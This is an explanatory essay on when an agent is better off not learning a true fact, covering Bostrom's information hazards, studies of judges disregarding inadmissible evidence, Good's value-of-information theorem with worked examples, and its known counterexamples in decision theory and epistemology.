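# When an agent is better off not learning a true fact

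## What does it mean for a true fact to harm the one who learns it?

An agent is any person, organisation or machine that makes choices to reach its goals. Learning a true fact usually helps an agent, because it can use the fact where it is relevant and otherwise act as before. But sometimes the agent would have done better not to learn the fact. Decision theorists, economists and psychologists have studied these cases for different reasons.

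Take someone at a murder mystery who overhears the killer's name during the interval. The second act is now much less fun.

Another example is a judge hearing a contract dispute in which the plaintiff says a film studio promised him a producer's credit. The judge has to listen to a recording to decide whether the studio may use it as evidence. In the recording, the plaintiff tells his lawyer that he got nervous and never asked for the credit. The law protects the conversation, so the judge excludes the recording and must then decide the case as though it did not exist.

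Finally, suppose a merchant wants to insure a cargo at sea, but everyone learns whether the ship survived a storm before the merchant can buy a policy. If the ship sank, no insurer will cover it, and if it survived, there is no risk left to insure against. The merchant would gladly have paid a modest premium for protection against a ruinous loss, but can no longer buy that protection.

### Harm to the learner

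Harmful information is true information that leaves the learner worse off, by the learner's own goals, than if they had not learned it. The definition excludes lies and mistakes because it is easy to explain how they cause harm.

A true fact harms someone who learns it if she ends up worse off than if it had been true without her knowing. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) describes a mother on her deathbed whose only son is fighting in a distant war. She faces one risk that he will die and another that a letter will tell her so. If he has died but the letter arrives after her own death, she dies in peace. Only the suffering that the letter causes counts as harm from information.

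Whether the recording harms the judge depends on the judge's own goals. It gives the judge a better idea of who is in the right, so a judge who cared only about that would have gained from hearing it. It does harm because the judge also aims to rule on the admissible evidence alone.

"Worse off" can mean worse off as things turned out or worse off in expectation, and the two can differ. A merchant who hears that the ship is safe saves the insurance premium and is better off for the news. But before the news came, a merchant who dislikes risk would have preferred to hear nothing. Conversely, a driver who hears a true report of a traffic jam, takes another road and has an accident there is worse off for having listened, but was right to listen. Only the expectation can guide an agent deciding whether to learn something, because the agent doesn't yet know how things will turn out.

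Bostrom's own term, "information hazard", is much broader, covering any risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is an information hazard even if the person reading it comes to no harm, because that person could use it to hurt many others. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* (2020) points out that some people use the phrase as if it meant only harm to the knower, and that this narrower group has no settled name ("knowledge hazards" is one proposal). A hazard is also only a risk of harm, which may never occur. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of the information are so much larger.

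### Bostrom's typology, from the knower's side

Bostrom classifies information hazards by how the information is transmitted and by their effects. The information can be transmitted as specific data, as a general idea, by drawing attention to something already public, by offering a template to imitate, by signalling something about the sender, or by evoking a reaction through vivid presentation. He groups the effects under adversaries, markets, human error, damage to valuable states of mind, computer systems, and dangerous technology. Many of the entries concern harm to other people or to society, but several concern harm to the person who learns the information.

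Spoiler hazards are the mildest. When Bostrom's father had to miss a televised soccer match, he would avoid all news until he could watch the repeat, and Bostrom's grandfather would drop hints that gave away the winner. The deathbed letter is a disappointment hazard, where the news itself causes the pain. Neither hazard requires a mistake by the learner, since a perfectly rational person can enjoy suspense and can grieve.

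Distraction and biasing hazards work through imperfections in how people think. An advertising jingle can crowd out the thoughts someone would rather be having, and a vivid description of a fine wine can weaken a recovering alcoholic's resolve (Bostrom groups temptation with distraction). Biasing hazards damage judgement. In a well-known experiment that Bostrom recounts, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated how many countries there are in Africa. Those who saw a higher number tended to give higher estimates, so learning a true fact about the wheel made their estimates worse. Even knowing about common biases can backfire, because it gives people clever grounds for dismissing inconvenient objections.

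Some facts harm the person who learns them because of what other people do about them. Bostrom's example of a knowing-too-much hazard is the death of Stalin's second wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, in 1932. She had apparently killed herself, but the official cause of death was appendicitis. Two doctors who declined to sign the false death certificate were later condemned in an allegedly unrelated trial and executed. The merchant's case is what Bostrom calls an unveiling hazard, where a market or a policy depends on shared ignorance. Better reasoning by the learner would not remove these harms, so they are the hardest cases for anyone who thinks the truth can harm only irrational agents.

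### Credence, utility and three kinds of value

Decision theory can put numbers on this. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence in that outcome. On the standard theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

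Suppose someone is about to buy a car and could first look up its safety rating, an example adapted from *Individual differences in information-seeking* (Kelly and Sharot, 2021). The buyer has a credence of 0.7 that the car is safe. Buying a safe car has a utility of 10, buying an unsafe one −20, and walking away 0. Without the rating, the buyer buys the car, because the expected utility of buying is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, which is more than the 0 from walking away.

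Now suppose that 90% of safe cars get a good rating, and 20% of unsafe ones do too. Conditionalization, the standard rule for updating, says that after learning some evidence, the new credence in a claim should equal the old credence in that claim given the evidence. The buyer's old credence that the car is safe and well rated was 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and that it is unsafe and well rated was 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. After a good rating, the credence that the car is safe rises to 0.63 / 0.69, or about 0.91, and the buyer buys it. After a bad rating, it drops to about 0.23, and the buyer doesn't. Looking up the rating first has an expected utility of 0.63 × 10 − 0.06 × 20 = 5.1, compared with 1 for buying without looking.

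The difference, 4.1, is the instrumental value of the information, which is how much learning it is expected to improve the results of the learner's choices. Under certain assumptions, the instrumental value of free evidence is never negative, a result known as Good's theorem.

Information can be worth having, or worth avoiding, in two other ways. Its epistemic value is how much learning it is expected to improve the accuracy of the learner's beliefs, whatever use the learner makes of them. Its hedonic value is the pleasure or distress that knowing brings, apart from choices and accuracy. Any two of the three can come apart:

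- **Instrumental and epistemic.** In many studies of curiosity, participants can find out early whether a reward or a punishment is coming but can do nothing about it. The information makes their beliefs more accurate and has no instrumental value. Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) report that humans and other animals reliably want it anyway, which is a problem for any theory that equates the value of information with the rewards it helps to secure.
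- **Instrumental and hedonic.** The dying mother may need to change her will. In that case the letter is useful to her and also devastating.
- **Epistemic and hedonic.** Someone who already overrates their own intelligence gets a good score on a trivia quiz. The score is real and pleasant to hear, and (this is another of Bostrom's examples) it may push their self-assessment further from the truth.

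People care about more than how knowledge makes them feel. Bostrom notes that on some theories of well-being, not knowing the central facts of one's own life makes that life worse even if it is happier. Someone might also have a basic preference not to know a particular thing. An account that defines harm by the learner's own goals can accommodate both, and on that account, whether the mother is better off without her letter depends on what she wants.

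Psychologists have a similar three-part scheme. In *How People Decide What They Want to Know*, Sharot and Sunstein (2020) proposed that people weigh how information will affect their actions, feelings and cognition, for better or worse. Kelly and Sharot tested the idea in five studies with 543 participants. In the first, people imagined that friends and family had rated them on 40 traits, such as "intelligent" or "unreliable", and indicated how much they wanted to see each rating. They wanted to see a rating more when they expected it to be useful, when they expected to feel better knowing than not knowing, and when they often thought about the trait. Kelly and Sharot call this last measure cognitive utility, but it is not the same as epistemic value, since a person can think about something constantly without getting any closer to the truth about it. Usefulness was the dominant motive for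 only a fifth of the participants. These results are decent evidence that the motives are distinct, but not that knowing can cause harm, because the study measured what people wanted to know and not whether knowing did them any good.

### Declining, deferring and ignoring

An agent that suspects a fact is harmful can decline to learn it, or defer learning it until a stated time or condition, as Bostrom's father did with the soccer results. Once the agent has learned the fact, it can only ignore the fact and act as though it were unknown.

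If people could easily ignore a fact they had learned, much of the problem would go away, at least where the harm comes through their own decisions. Ignoring the fact would not restore the merchant's insurance. Courts have a practical interest in whether people can ignore what they know. They first try blinding, which means keeping the fact from the person who has to judge, but this sometimes fails, and a judge who rules on whether evidence is admissible has usually seen it.

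Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, gave sitting judges the producer's-credit case as a written scenario. Of the judges who never learned of the recording, 55.6% (25 of 45) found for the plaintiff, compared with 29.2% (7 of 24) of those who learned what was on it and excluded it. Another 12 judges admitted the recording, and 3 of them found for the plaintiff. The groups are small, but there is little sign that excluding the recording cancelled much of its effect.

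Another of their scenarios concerned damages for a man who had lost an arm. Judges who knew that he had demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks awarded $2.21 million on average, compared with $808,000 for judges who had heard no figure. A demand of $175,000 lowered the average award from nearly $1.4 million to $612,000. The materials reminded the judges that settlement talks were inadmissible.

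The judges did manage to disregard some information. They ignored a confession that the police had obtained by violating the defendant's right to a lawyer, and they set aside what a search had turned up when deciding whether there had been good grounds for it. These were hypothetical cases on paper, and a real trial might give judges more reason to try hard to ignore such information. But Wistrich and his co-authors observe that it would also give them more reason to want the just result, which could make the information harder to ignore.

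Lay people have similar trouble. Engel, Golder and Rahal, in *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?*, ran online experiments on prior convictions and wiretapped confessions with 1,432 Americans, and describe people as often "unable or unwilling" to ignore what they should disregard. Jurors who are unwilling, for example because they think the rule is wrong, have not suffered a lapse of mental control. Training may help somewhat. In the experiments behind *Can jurors disregard inadmissible evidence?* (2025), mock jurors who received a specially designed package of interventions convicted less often than those who got only the standard judicial instructions. But overcorrection would also lower the conviction rate, so this result does not settle whether the jurors had put the evidence out of mind.

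Since an agent can't reliably ignore a fact once it has learned it, a lot depends on what it does beforehand, and that takes some knowledge of its own mind. The general name for this is metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and learning and steering them accordingly. Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, traces the word to the psychologist John Flavell in the 1970s and describes a later account by Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens. In that account, thinking happens at one level, and the agent keeps a running model of it at a second level. Monitoring sends feedback up to the second level, and control sends commands back down. A student is monitoring when she notices that she hasn't understood a page, and exercising control when she decides to reread it.

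People normally use metacognition to get information. They use it less often to turn information away, but it still has two parts, monitoring one's own thinking and acting on what one notices. Some of the judges noticed that they could not trust themselves with what they now knew, and they acted on that. A few wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw in the recording case, and one drew an extra answer box, labelled it "recuse self" and ticked it. The monitoring can also go wrong. Proust describes how, in hurried reasoning, an answer can seem correct because it came easily, and a confident feeling that one can put a fact out of mind may be no more reliable.

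In March 2024, Chi Nguyen's *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* listed "Metacognition for areas where it is better for you to avoid information" as a research aim for AI. Nguyen notes that on some views of decision theory, true information can never harm an agent that responds to it rationally. Nguyen finds those views somewhat plausible, but not convincing enough to bet on.

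## Why does standard decision theory say that free information cannot hurt?

Looking up the safety rating helped the car buyer because a bad rating would have stopped the purchase. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good showed that, whatever the numbers in the example, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by taking in free evidence before it chooses. It expects to do better if it thinks the evidence might change its choice.

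Suppose a patient has a 0.3 chance of having an illness. Treatment has a utility of 80 if the patient is ill and 60 if the patient is healthy, since it has side effects. Going untreated has a utility of 0 if the patient is ill and 100 if the patient is healthy. Without further information, the expected utility of treatment is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66 and that of going untreated is 0.7 × 100 = 70, so the patient narrowly prefers to go untreated.

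A free and perfect test would let the patient choose treatment only if ill, giving an expected utility of 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 100 = 94. Suppose instead that the test gives the right result for 80% of ill people and 80% of healthy people. The chance of being ill and testing positive is 0.24, and the chance of being healthy and testing positive is 0.14. After a positive result, the patient's credence in being ill rises to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, and after a negative one it falls to about 0.10. Treatment is better whenever that credence is above one third, so the patient accepts treatment after a positive result and refuses it after a negative one.

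The table splits each choice's expected utility into the part from cases with a positive result and the part from cases with a negative one. For example, the entry for treating after a positive result is 0.24 × 80 + 0.14 × 60 = 27.6.

| | Positive result (0.38) | Negative result (0.62) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 27.6 | 38.4 | 66 |
| Don't treat | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Better choice for each result | 27.6 | 56 | 83.6 |

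Without the test, the patient has to pick a whole row, but with it, the patient can pick the larger entry in each column. This can't give a lower total than the best row, because every entry in that row is still available.

### The proof

The general proof has the same structure. Let g(a, e) be the agent's credence that the answer will be e, multiplied by the expected utility of act a given e.

1. The expected utility of act a before looking is the sum of g(a, e) over all the possible answers. This is because the agent's present credence in any state of the world equals the average of the credences it might have after looking, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is.
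2. An agent that chooses now picks the act with the largest sum. Call that act b.
3. An agent that looks first will pick, after each answer e, whichever act has the largest g(a, e). The expected utility of looking first is the sum of these maxima.
4. For each answer, the largest g(a, e) is at least as large as g(b, e), because b is still one of the options. Adding up over the answers gives

Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ Σₑ g(b, e) = maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e).

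The left side is the average value of the best choices after each answer, and the right side is the value of the best single choice before any answer. The two sides are equal only if b would still be among the best acts after every answer the agent thinks possible. For instance, a test that is right 53% of the time neither helps nor harms the patient, because a positive result raises the credence in illness only to about 0.326, just short of a third.

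Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares the agent to a government that wants to maximise the total income of the United States. The government can impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state whichever regime is best for that state. The second policy can't produce a lower total than the first, provided everyone lives in exactly one state.

### True results that mislead

The theorem concerns expected utility, so free, true evidence can still make things worse in a particular case. In the example, 14% of the time the patient is healthy but tests positive. The patient then learns a true fact, that the test came back positive, but accepts treatment because of it and ends up with 60 instead of 100. The 24% of cases in which an ill patient tests positive and gets 80 instead of 0 outweigh this loss. Overall, the test raises expected utility by 0.24 × 80 − 0.14 × 40 = 13.6, from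 70 to 83.6.

Evidence can mislead even when no unreliable test is involved. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives the example of someone who thinks it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy outside. Staying in has a utility of 8. Going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so this person plans to stay in. They then learn for certain that it isn't raining, which raises the expected utility of going out to 10. They go out, but it is windy, so they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have had by staying in. Finding out whether it was raining was still a good idea beforehand, because they would go out unless it was raining and get 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 8 in rain. That averages about 9.3, compared with 8 for staying in without finding out.

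### Earlier versions of the theorem

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces this puzzle in detail. If probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, a horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it and another given everything known about the race, and both are correct. Good gave a practical reason to prefer the better-informed probability, which is that betting on it has at least as high an expected utility.

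However, Ayer's question was about using evidence an agent already has, while the theorem is about gathering more. Good replied that existing evidence is like a record, and that consulting a record is an observation. If he is right, the theorem also covers whether to consult one's own notes or memory.

Several people had reached the main idea earlier. Charles Sanders Peirce's note on the economy of research, which Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) dates to 1879, weighed the precision of a scientific result against the cost of reaching it. In *§23. Economy of Research*, Peirce observed that the value of knowledge rises more slowly as the knowledge becomes fuller. He asked when further research stops being worth its cost, whereas Good's theorem covers free information.

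Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, proved a version of the theorem in a two-page note published only decades later, as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). He plotted the best expected utility an agent can get against its credence in some claim and showed that the curve bends upwards. For the patient, the curve is V-shaped, with its lowest point at a credence of one third, where the two options are equally good. The 80% test moves the patient's credence from 0.3 to either 0.63 or 0.10, where the best choices are worth about 72.6 and 90.3. The average of these values, weighted by the probability of each result, is 83.6. This average lies on the straight line between the two points, which never runs below the curve because the curve bends upwards. The curve also shows when information is most useful. A perfect test is worth 24 to this patient, 26.7 to one whose credence in illness is exactly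 a third, and only 4 to one whose credence is 0.05.

The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931, and Pettigrew credits her with the first published account of the practical value of gathering evidence. She compared two people making the same series of bets, one of whom knows more about each case. Torsell illustrates the argument with a bag of coins in which red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%. Someone who can't see the colours has to bet the same way on every coin, while someone who can see them can either do the same or bet differently on red and blue. Leonard Savage gave an independent proof in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which set out the decision theory Good used.

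### What the proof assumes

If an agent can expect learning a fact for free to leave it worse off, at least one assumption of the proof must be false in its situation. Skyrms set out several of these assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*.

One condition is that the evidence is free. Ahmed and Salow count money, time, lost opportunities and anything else the agent would regard as a cost. Skyrms puts the condition more formally: an outcome must have the same utility whether or not the agent has received the evidence. This excludes hedonic costs, such as a spoiled ending or a mother's grief at a letter. Suppose a positive result from the 80% test would cause the patient distress worth 40 units of utility, whatever happened next. The expected distress is 0.38 × 40 = 15.2, which is more than the 13.6 the patient gains from better decisions, so it would be rational to refuse the test. This doesn't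 refute Good's theorem, which applies only when the evidence is free.

Always getting more information may hurt an agent even if each piece is free. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always learn one more thing for free and can put off its decision for as long as it likes. If it always chose to learn more, it would never act.

The proof also assumes that looking changes neither the relevant parts of the world nor the agent's options. Skyrms takes a counterexample from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. Step 4 of the proof requires the best uninformed choice to remain available, but the merchant from the previous section can no longer buy insurance once the news is out. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that other people's responses to information can leave everyone worse off.

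The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalize on what it learns and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Skyrms gives two deliberately silly exceptions: a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that even an agent that is merely unsure how it will update can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant information.

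This assumption can be weakened, because step 1 doesn't require the agent to learn a proposition and conditionalize on it. Skyrms shows that it is enough for the agent to trust its future credences. For example, on the supposition that it will end up with a credence of 0.8 in some claim, its credence in that claim now should be 0.8. The theorem then holds even if the agent's beliefs change because it glimpsed something it can't describe, or because it thought the matter over. The condition fails for Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe but doesn't think that this would make them any safer.

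Good also assumes that the agent has one exact credence in each claim and ranks options by expected utility alone. These assumptions exclude agents whose credences are ranges and agents who give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Some of these agents can have reason to refuse free evidence.

### Evidence that doesn't reveal itself

In the tax example, everyone had to live in exactly one state. Likewise, the possible answers an agent could receive as evidence must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in each possible situation. An agent that conditionalizes on the true answer then also knows which answer it got.

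Ahmed and Salow describe a case where this seems to fail. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position on either side, so the possible answers overlap. For example, if the hand is at 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and if it is at 52, they learn that it is at 51, 52 or 53.

Now suppose the agent is offered two bets at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the hand is at an odd number, and the other pays a dollar if it is at an even number. Before looking, the agent gives each bet a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves three possibilities, two of which are even. The agent's credence in "even" rises to two thirds, so it buys the even bet and loses 60 cents. Wherever else the hand is, a glance likewise leads the agent to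 buy the losing bet. The agent can work this out in advance, so it should refuse to look.

The agent can't avoid the loss by reasoning that it would see 52, 53 and 54 only if the hand were at 53, because it doesn't know exactly what it has learned. One objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is, so the case is impossible. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious, and that a supposed platitude like "look before you leap, if looking is free" shouldn't depend on it. Another objection is that a real glance would make the agent more confident in the middle position than in its neighbours. With a credence of 0.8 in the middle and 0.1 in each neighbour, the agent would buy the winning bet. So the harm depends on how the glance spreads the agent's credence as well as on the overlap.

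Whether looking counts as harmful here also depends on whether one uses the agent's expectations from before or after it looks. After looking, the agent always expects to make about 7 cents from its bet, so averaging its later expectations makes looking seem worthwhile. Pettigrew discusses a similar case with four possibilities and argues against measuring the value of evidence this way, since the agent knows beforehand that it will lose. That seems right, because an agent deciding whether to look has to go by what it expects to receive when it makes that decision.

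### Priors over infinitely many possibilities

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), London and Mohseni credit Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld with showing in 2008 that the theorem can also fail for some unusual priors (a prior is the set of credences an agent starts with). These priors violate countable additivity, which requires the credences in a sequence of mutually exclusive possibilities to add up to the credence that one of them is true, even if the sequence is infinite.

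For example, suppose someone has written a positive whole number on each of two cards, and an agent thinks every number is equally likely. Its credence in any particular number must be 0, because infinitely many equal positive credences would add up to more than 1. By symmetry, its credence that the second number is higher is one half. It therefore turns down a bet that costs 60 and pays 100 if the second number is higher, since the bet's expected value is −10.

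Now the agent turns over the first card and sees a million. Only a million numbers are equal or lower, and infinitely many are higher, so it becomes certain that the second number is higher and buys the bet. It would have done the same whatever number the first card showed. Before turning over the card, the agent can foresee that looking would lead it to buy a bet it currently considers bad, so it would pay up to 10 not to look. The proof fails at step 1, because a present credence of one half can't be an average of later credences that are all 1.

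Statisticians sometimes use flat priors like this for convenience. But the problem doesn't arise for an agent that only considers numbers up to some limit, however large, so it gives little reason to turn down information in everyday life.

### Schwarz's hidden premises

Wolfgang Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021) shows that Good's conclusion fails in some cases even when the agent will conditionalize and maximise expected utility, and the answer to its question makes no difference to what any act is worth in a given state. To find out why, Schwarz reconstructs the proof by separately working out the expected utility of choosing now and of looking first, then asks what would guarantee that looking first is at least as good.

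The result holds only if looking is not itself evidence about the payoffs. Suppose someone who is good at predicting the agent's behaviour has put money in one of two boxes. If she predicted that the agent would look out of the window to check for rain, she put $1 in the black box. If she predicted that it wouldn't look, she put $2 in the white box. The agent initially thinks the two predictions are equally likely, so it values the white box at $1 and the black box at 50 cents. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box. If it looks, it will become confident that she predicted this and take the black box, even though the weather has nothing to do with the money. On causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about, the agent should therefore not look.

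Another unstated premise is that the value of choosing without the information equals the expected value, beforehand, of the best available act. In Schwarz's counterexample, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if it had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box. An agent that doesn't know its own inclinations may think each box equally likely to contain the dollar, so each looks worth 50 cents. But if it chooses without further evidence, it is sure to get the dollar. If it first reads a note that names the right box with 90% reliability, it will follow the note and can expect only 90 cents. Schwarz also describes a variant of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about predicted choices, in which the theorem fails for agents that treat their own acts as evidence about the world.

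The most general of the hidden premises is that the things an agent might learn, accurately described, form a partition. Suppose someone prefers a crime novel to a biography but could first read a plot summary. They think they would enjoy the novel whoever the murderer is, so their credence that they would enjoy it, given that the butler did it, is high. But once they have *learned* that the butler did it, their credence that they would enjoy it is low. They have learned both who the murderer is and that they know it, and the second fact ruins the book. An accurate description of each possible answer would therefore be "the butler did it, and I know that he did", or the same for another suspect. These answers don't form a partition, because they leave out every situation in which the reader doesn't know who did it. Schwarz thinks this is true of every realistic case, since learning something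 normally involves learning that one has learned it.

A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested that reading the novel without knowing the ending and reading it knowing the ending are two different acts. This removes the paradox, but Good's theorem still doesn't apply, because the act the reader preferred before learning the ending is no longer available afterwards. On either description, the agent has to check whether knowing the answer would itself change the value of its options. For a medical test or a safety rating, it often changes their value very little, and the theorem is then a good guide.

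## Can true evidence make beliefs less accurate?

Good's theorem concerns the results of an agent's choices. An agent may also want accurate beliefs, even if it never acts on them. Learning a true fact can sometimes make its beliefs less accurate, but a similar theorem shows that under certain assumptions, the agent should never expect this.

The best-known measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the agent's credence in a claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score means a more accurate belief. The patient deciding on treatment has a credence of 0.3 in being ill, so the score is 0.7² = 0.49 if the patient is ill and 0.3² = 0.09 if not. The patient's expected inaccuracy is therefore 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

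The 80% test changes these scores as follows.

| | Chance | Inaccuracy before | Inaccuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, tests positive | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Ill, tests negative | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Healthy, tests positive | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Healthy, tests negative | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.21 | 0.14 |

One time in five, the result moves the patient's credence away from the truth. In the worst case, an ill patient tests negative, and the inaccuracy of their credence rises from 0.49 to about 0.82. On average, the gains in accuracy from the other results outweigh these losses.

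A positive result also leaves the patient less sure than before. The patient's credence in being ill is now 0.63, which raises their expected inaccuracy from 0.21 to 0.23. But the test still helped, because a patient who kept the old credence of 0.3 after a positive result should expect an inaccuracy of 0.34.

### The theorem for accuracy

An agent never expects free evidence to make its beliefs less accurate, provided that the possible answers form a partition, the agent will conditionalize on the true one, and its measure of accuracy is "strictly proper". Under these conditions, it expects an improvement if it thinks the evidence might change its credences at all. Pettigrew credits Graham Oddie with proving the general result in 1997 and Wayne Myrvold with extending it in 2012. Good's theorem, by contrast, guarantees an expected gain only if the evidence might change a choice. The test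 that is right 53% of the time is useless for choosing a treatment, but it lowers the patient's expected inaccuracy from 0.21 to about 0.209.

A score is strictly proper if every agent with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any specific alternative. The Brier score has this property. If an agent's credence in a claim is p, it expects a credence of x to have an inaccuracy of

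p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (p − x)²,

which is lowest when x = p.

The proof then works like Good's, with credences in place of acts. Conditionalizing on an answer produces the credences with the lowest expected inaccuracy given that answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* derives this step from propriety, following a 2006 paper by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace. The old credences can do no better than these after any answer, and so no better on average. With the Brier score, the expected gain is the average squared distance that the credence moves. For the patient, that is 0.38 × 0.332² + 0.62 × 0.203², or about 0.067.

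To see why the score has to be proper, suppose that inaccuracy were the fourth power of the distance from the truth. An agent with a credence of 0.5 would have an inaccuracy of 0.0625 whatever the truth was. A test that is right 70% of the time would move its credence to 0.7 or 0.3, for an expected inaccuracy of about 0.078, so the agent would refuse the test. But an agent that is 70% confident of something would also minimize its expected inaccuracy by lowering its credence to about 0.57, even with no evidence for doing so, which is a reason to reject the score rather than the test.

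Pettigrew argues that strict propriety is consistent with the theorem. An agent expects its present credences to be more accurate than any other specific set of credences, but it can still expect learning to improve them. Before taking the test, the patient wouldn't swap 0.3 for either 0.63 or 0.10, but would agree to move to 0.63 if the result is positive and to 0.10 if it is negative.

Whether a fact has made someone's beliefs less accurate can depend on which strictly proper score is used. In an example of Pettigrew's, someone has credences of 0.1 in sun, 0.4 in wind and 0.5 in rain. It is sunny, and they learn that it isn't raining. Their credences in sun and wind double to 0.2 and 0.8. They have ruled out a falsehood and become more confident of the truth, but their average Brier inaccuracy over the three claims rises from 0.407 to 0.427 because they are now so confident of wind. Pettigrew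 also describes a strictly proper score based on logarithms. For these three claims, it depends only on the credence in the true one, so the same change improves accuracy by that score.

### Evidence that an agent can misidentify

Like Good's theorem, the accuracy theorem requires the possible pieces of evidence to form a partition. The unmarked clock shows that without one, learning a truth can make beliefs less accurate. Wherever the hand is, a glance lowers the agent's credence in the truth about whether its position is odd or even from a half to a third. The agent's inaccuracy on that question rises from 0.25 to 0.44. It can predict this before looking, even though it will learn only truths and conditionalize on them correctly.

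In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das gives a case that doesn't rely on the clock example's assumption that people can learn something without being able to tell that they have. Das argues that the principle of always using free evidence conflicts with two widely held views. One is that rational agents conditionalize. The other, evidence externalism, is that evidence can include facts about the outside world, such as that a wall is red, and not only facts about how things seem.

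Suppose someone is about to look at and smell a wall. They have credence 0.99 that it is red and made of sandalwood, 0.005 that it is white sandalwood under a red light, and 0.005 that it is red but made of ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. They know that at most one of these tricks is being used.

If there is no trick, they learn that the wall is red and made of sandalwood, and their credence in this rises to 1. If the wall is white, they learn by smell that it is sandalwood. They don't learn that it is red, because it isn't, but it looks red, so they can't tell that they haven't learned this. They can rule out only ordinary wood, so their credence in "red and sandalwood" rises to 0.99 / 0.995, or about 0.995. It rises to the same value if the wood is ordinary. Their credence therefore goes up whatever they find, and Das calls this kind of inquiry biased.

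Suppose they can choose between a sure payment of 0.9925 and a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red and made of sandalwood. Before looking, they think the bet is worth 0.99, so they prefer the sure payment. After looking, they will prefer the bet in every case. If they can choose either before or after looking, they should choose before. Das shows that one can construct a pair of options like this for any biased inquiry.

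Das's argument is about choices. By the Brier score, the person's beliefs about the wall get slightly more accurate on average, because the gain in accuracy when there is no trick just outweighs the loss when there is one. For the claim that the wall is red and made of sandalwood, expected inaccuracy falls from 0.0099 to about 0.0098998. So an improvement in the Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions.

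*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) sets out a condition called Total Trust, which applies to an agent's estimates of any quantity, including how likely a claim is to be true. When the agent supposes that its later estimate will be at least some number, its present estimate on that supposition must also be at least that number. The paper proves that an agent meets this condition exactly when it would be content to use its later credences for every possible decision. An agent also meets it exactly when it expects its later estimates to be at least as accurate as its present ones on every score in a wide class of strictly proper scores.

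The person at the wall fails the test because they are certain that their later credence in "red and sandalwood" will be at least 0.994, but their present credence is 0.99. A strictly proper score would show a loss of accuracy if it depended mainly on whether a credence was on the right side of numbers between 0.99 and 0.994.

Total Trust is weaker than Skyrms's condition from the previous section, which requires an agent to match its future credence exactly. Suppose someone thinks a painting is equally likely to be real or fake. They expect that after looking, they will be 90% confident that it is real if it is, and 80% confident that it is fake if it is. Supposing they end up 90% confident that it is real, they should now be certain that it is, so they violate Skyrms's condition. But they would still gain by looking, since they will be closer to the truth either way.

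### Ways to keep the value of looking

In *Evidence*, Dorst argues that cases like the wall can't arise. He imagines someone looking at two paintings who can recognise a real one but can't be sure that a fake is fake. Suppose only the first is real. The person learns that it is real but stays unsure about the second, so they are certain that if only one painting is real, it is the first. For all they know, both are real, so this conditional must also be true if both are real, and Dorst's assumptions imply that they would be certain of it in that case. But the same reasoning, starting from the case where only the second is real, implies that if both were real, they would be certain that if only one is real, it is the second.

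Dorst concludes that this description of the evidence is wrong. He argues that the possibility that both paintings are real covers several possibilities, which differ in whether the person has a firmer grip on the first painting than on the second. Once these are separated, any two sets of possibilities that the evidence might leave open are nested, meaning that either they don't overlap or one contains the other. This rules out biased inquiries like the one in the wall example.

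Das replies that this is arbitrary. Someone who sees that a wall is red has learned nothing that rules out only some of the ways it could be red and made of sandalwood. Sight and smell can also be equally reliable, and then there is no reason for either piece of knowledge to be firmer than the other. The reply is strong if the senses provide evidence independently, as externalists usually suppose.

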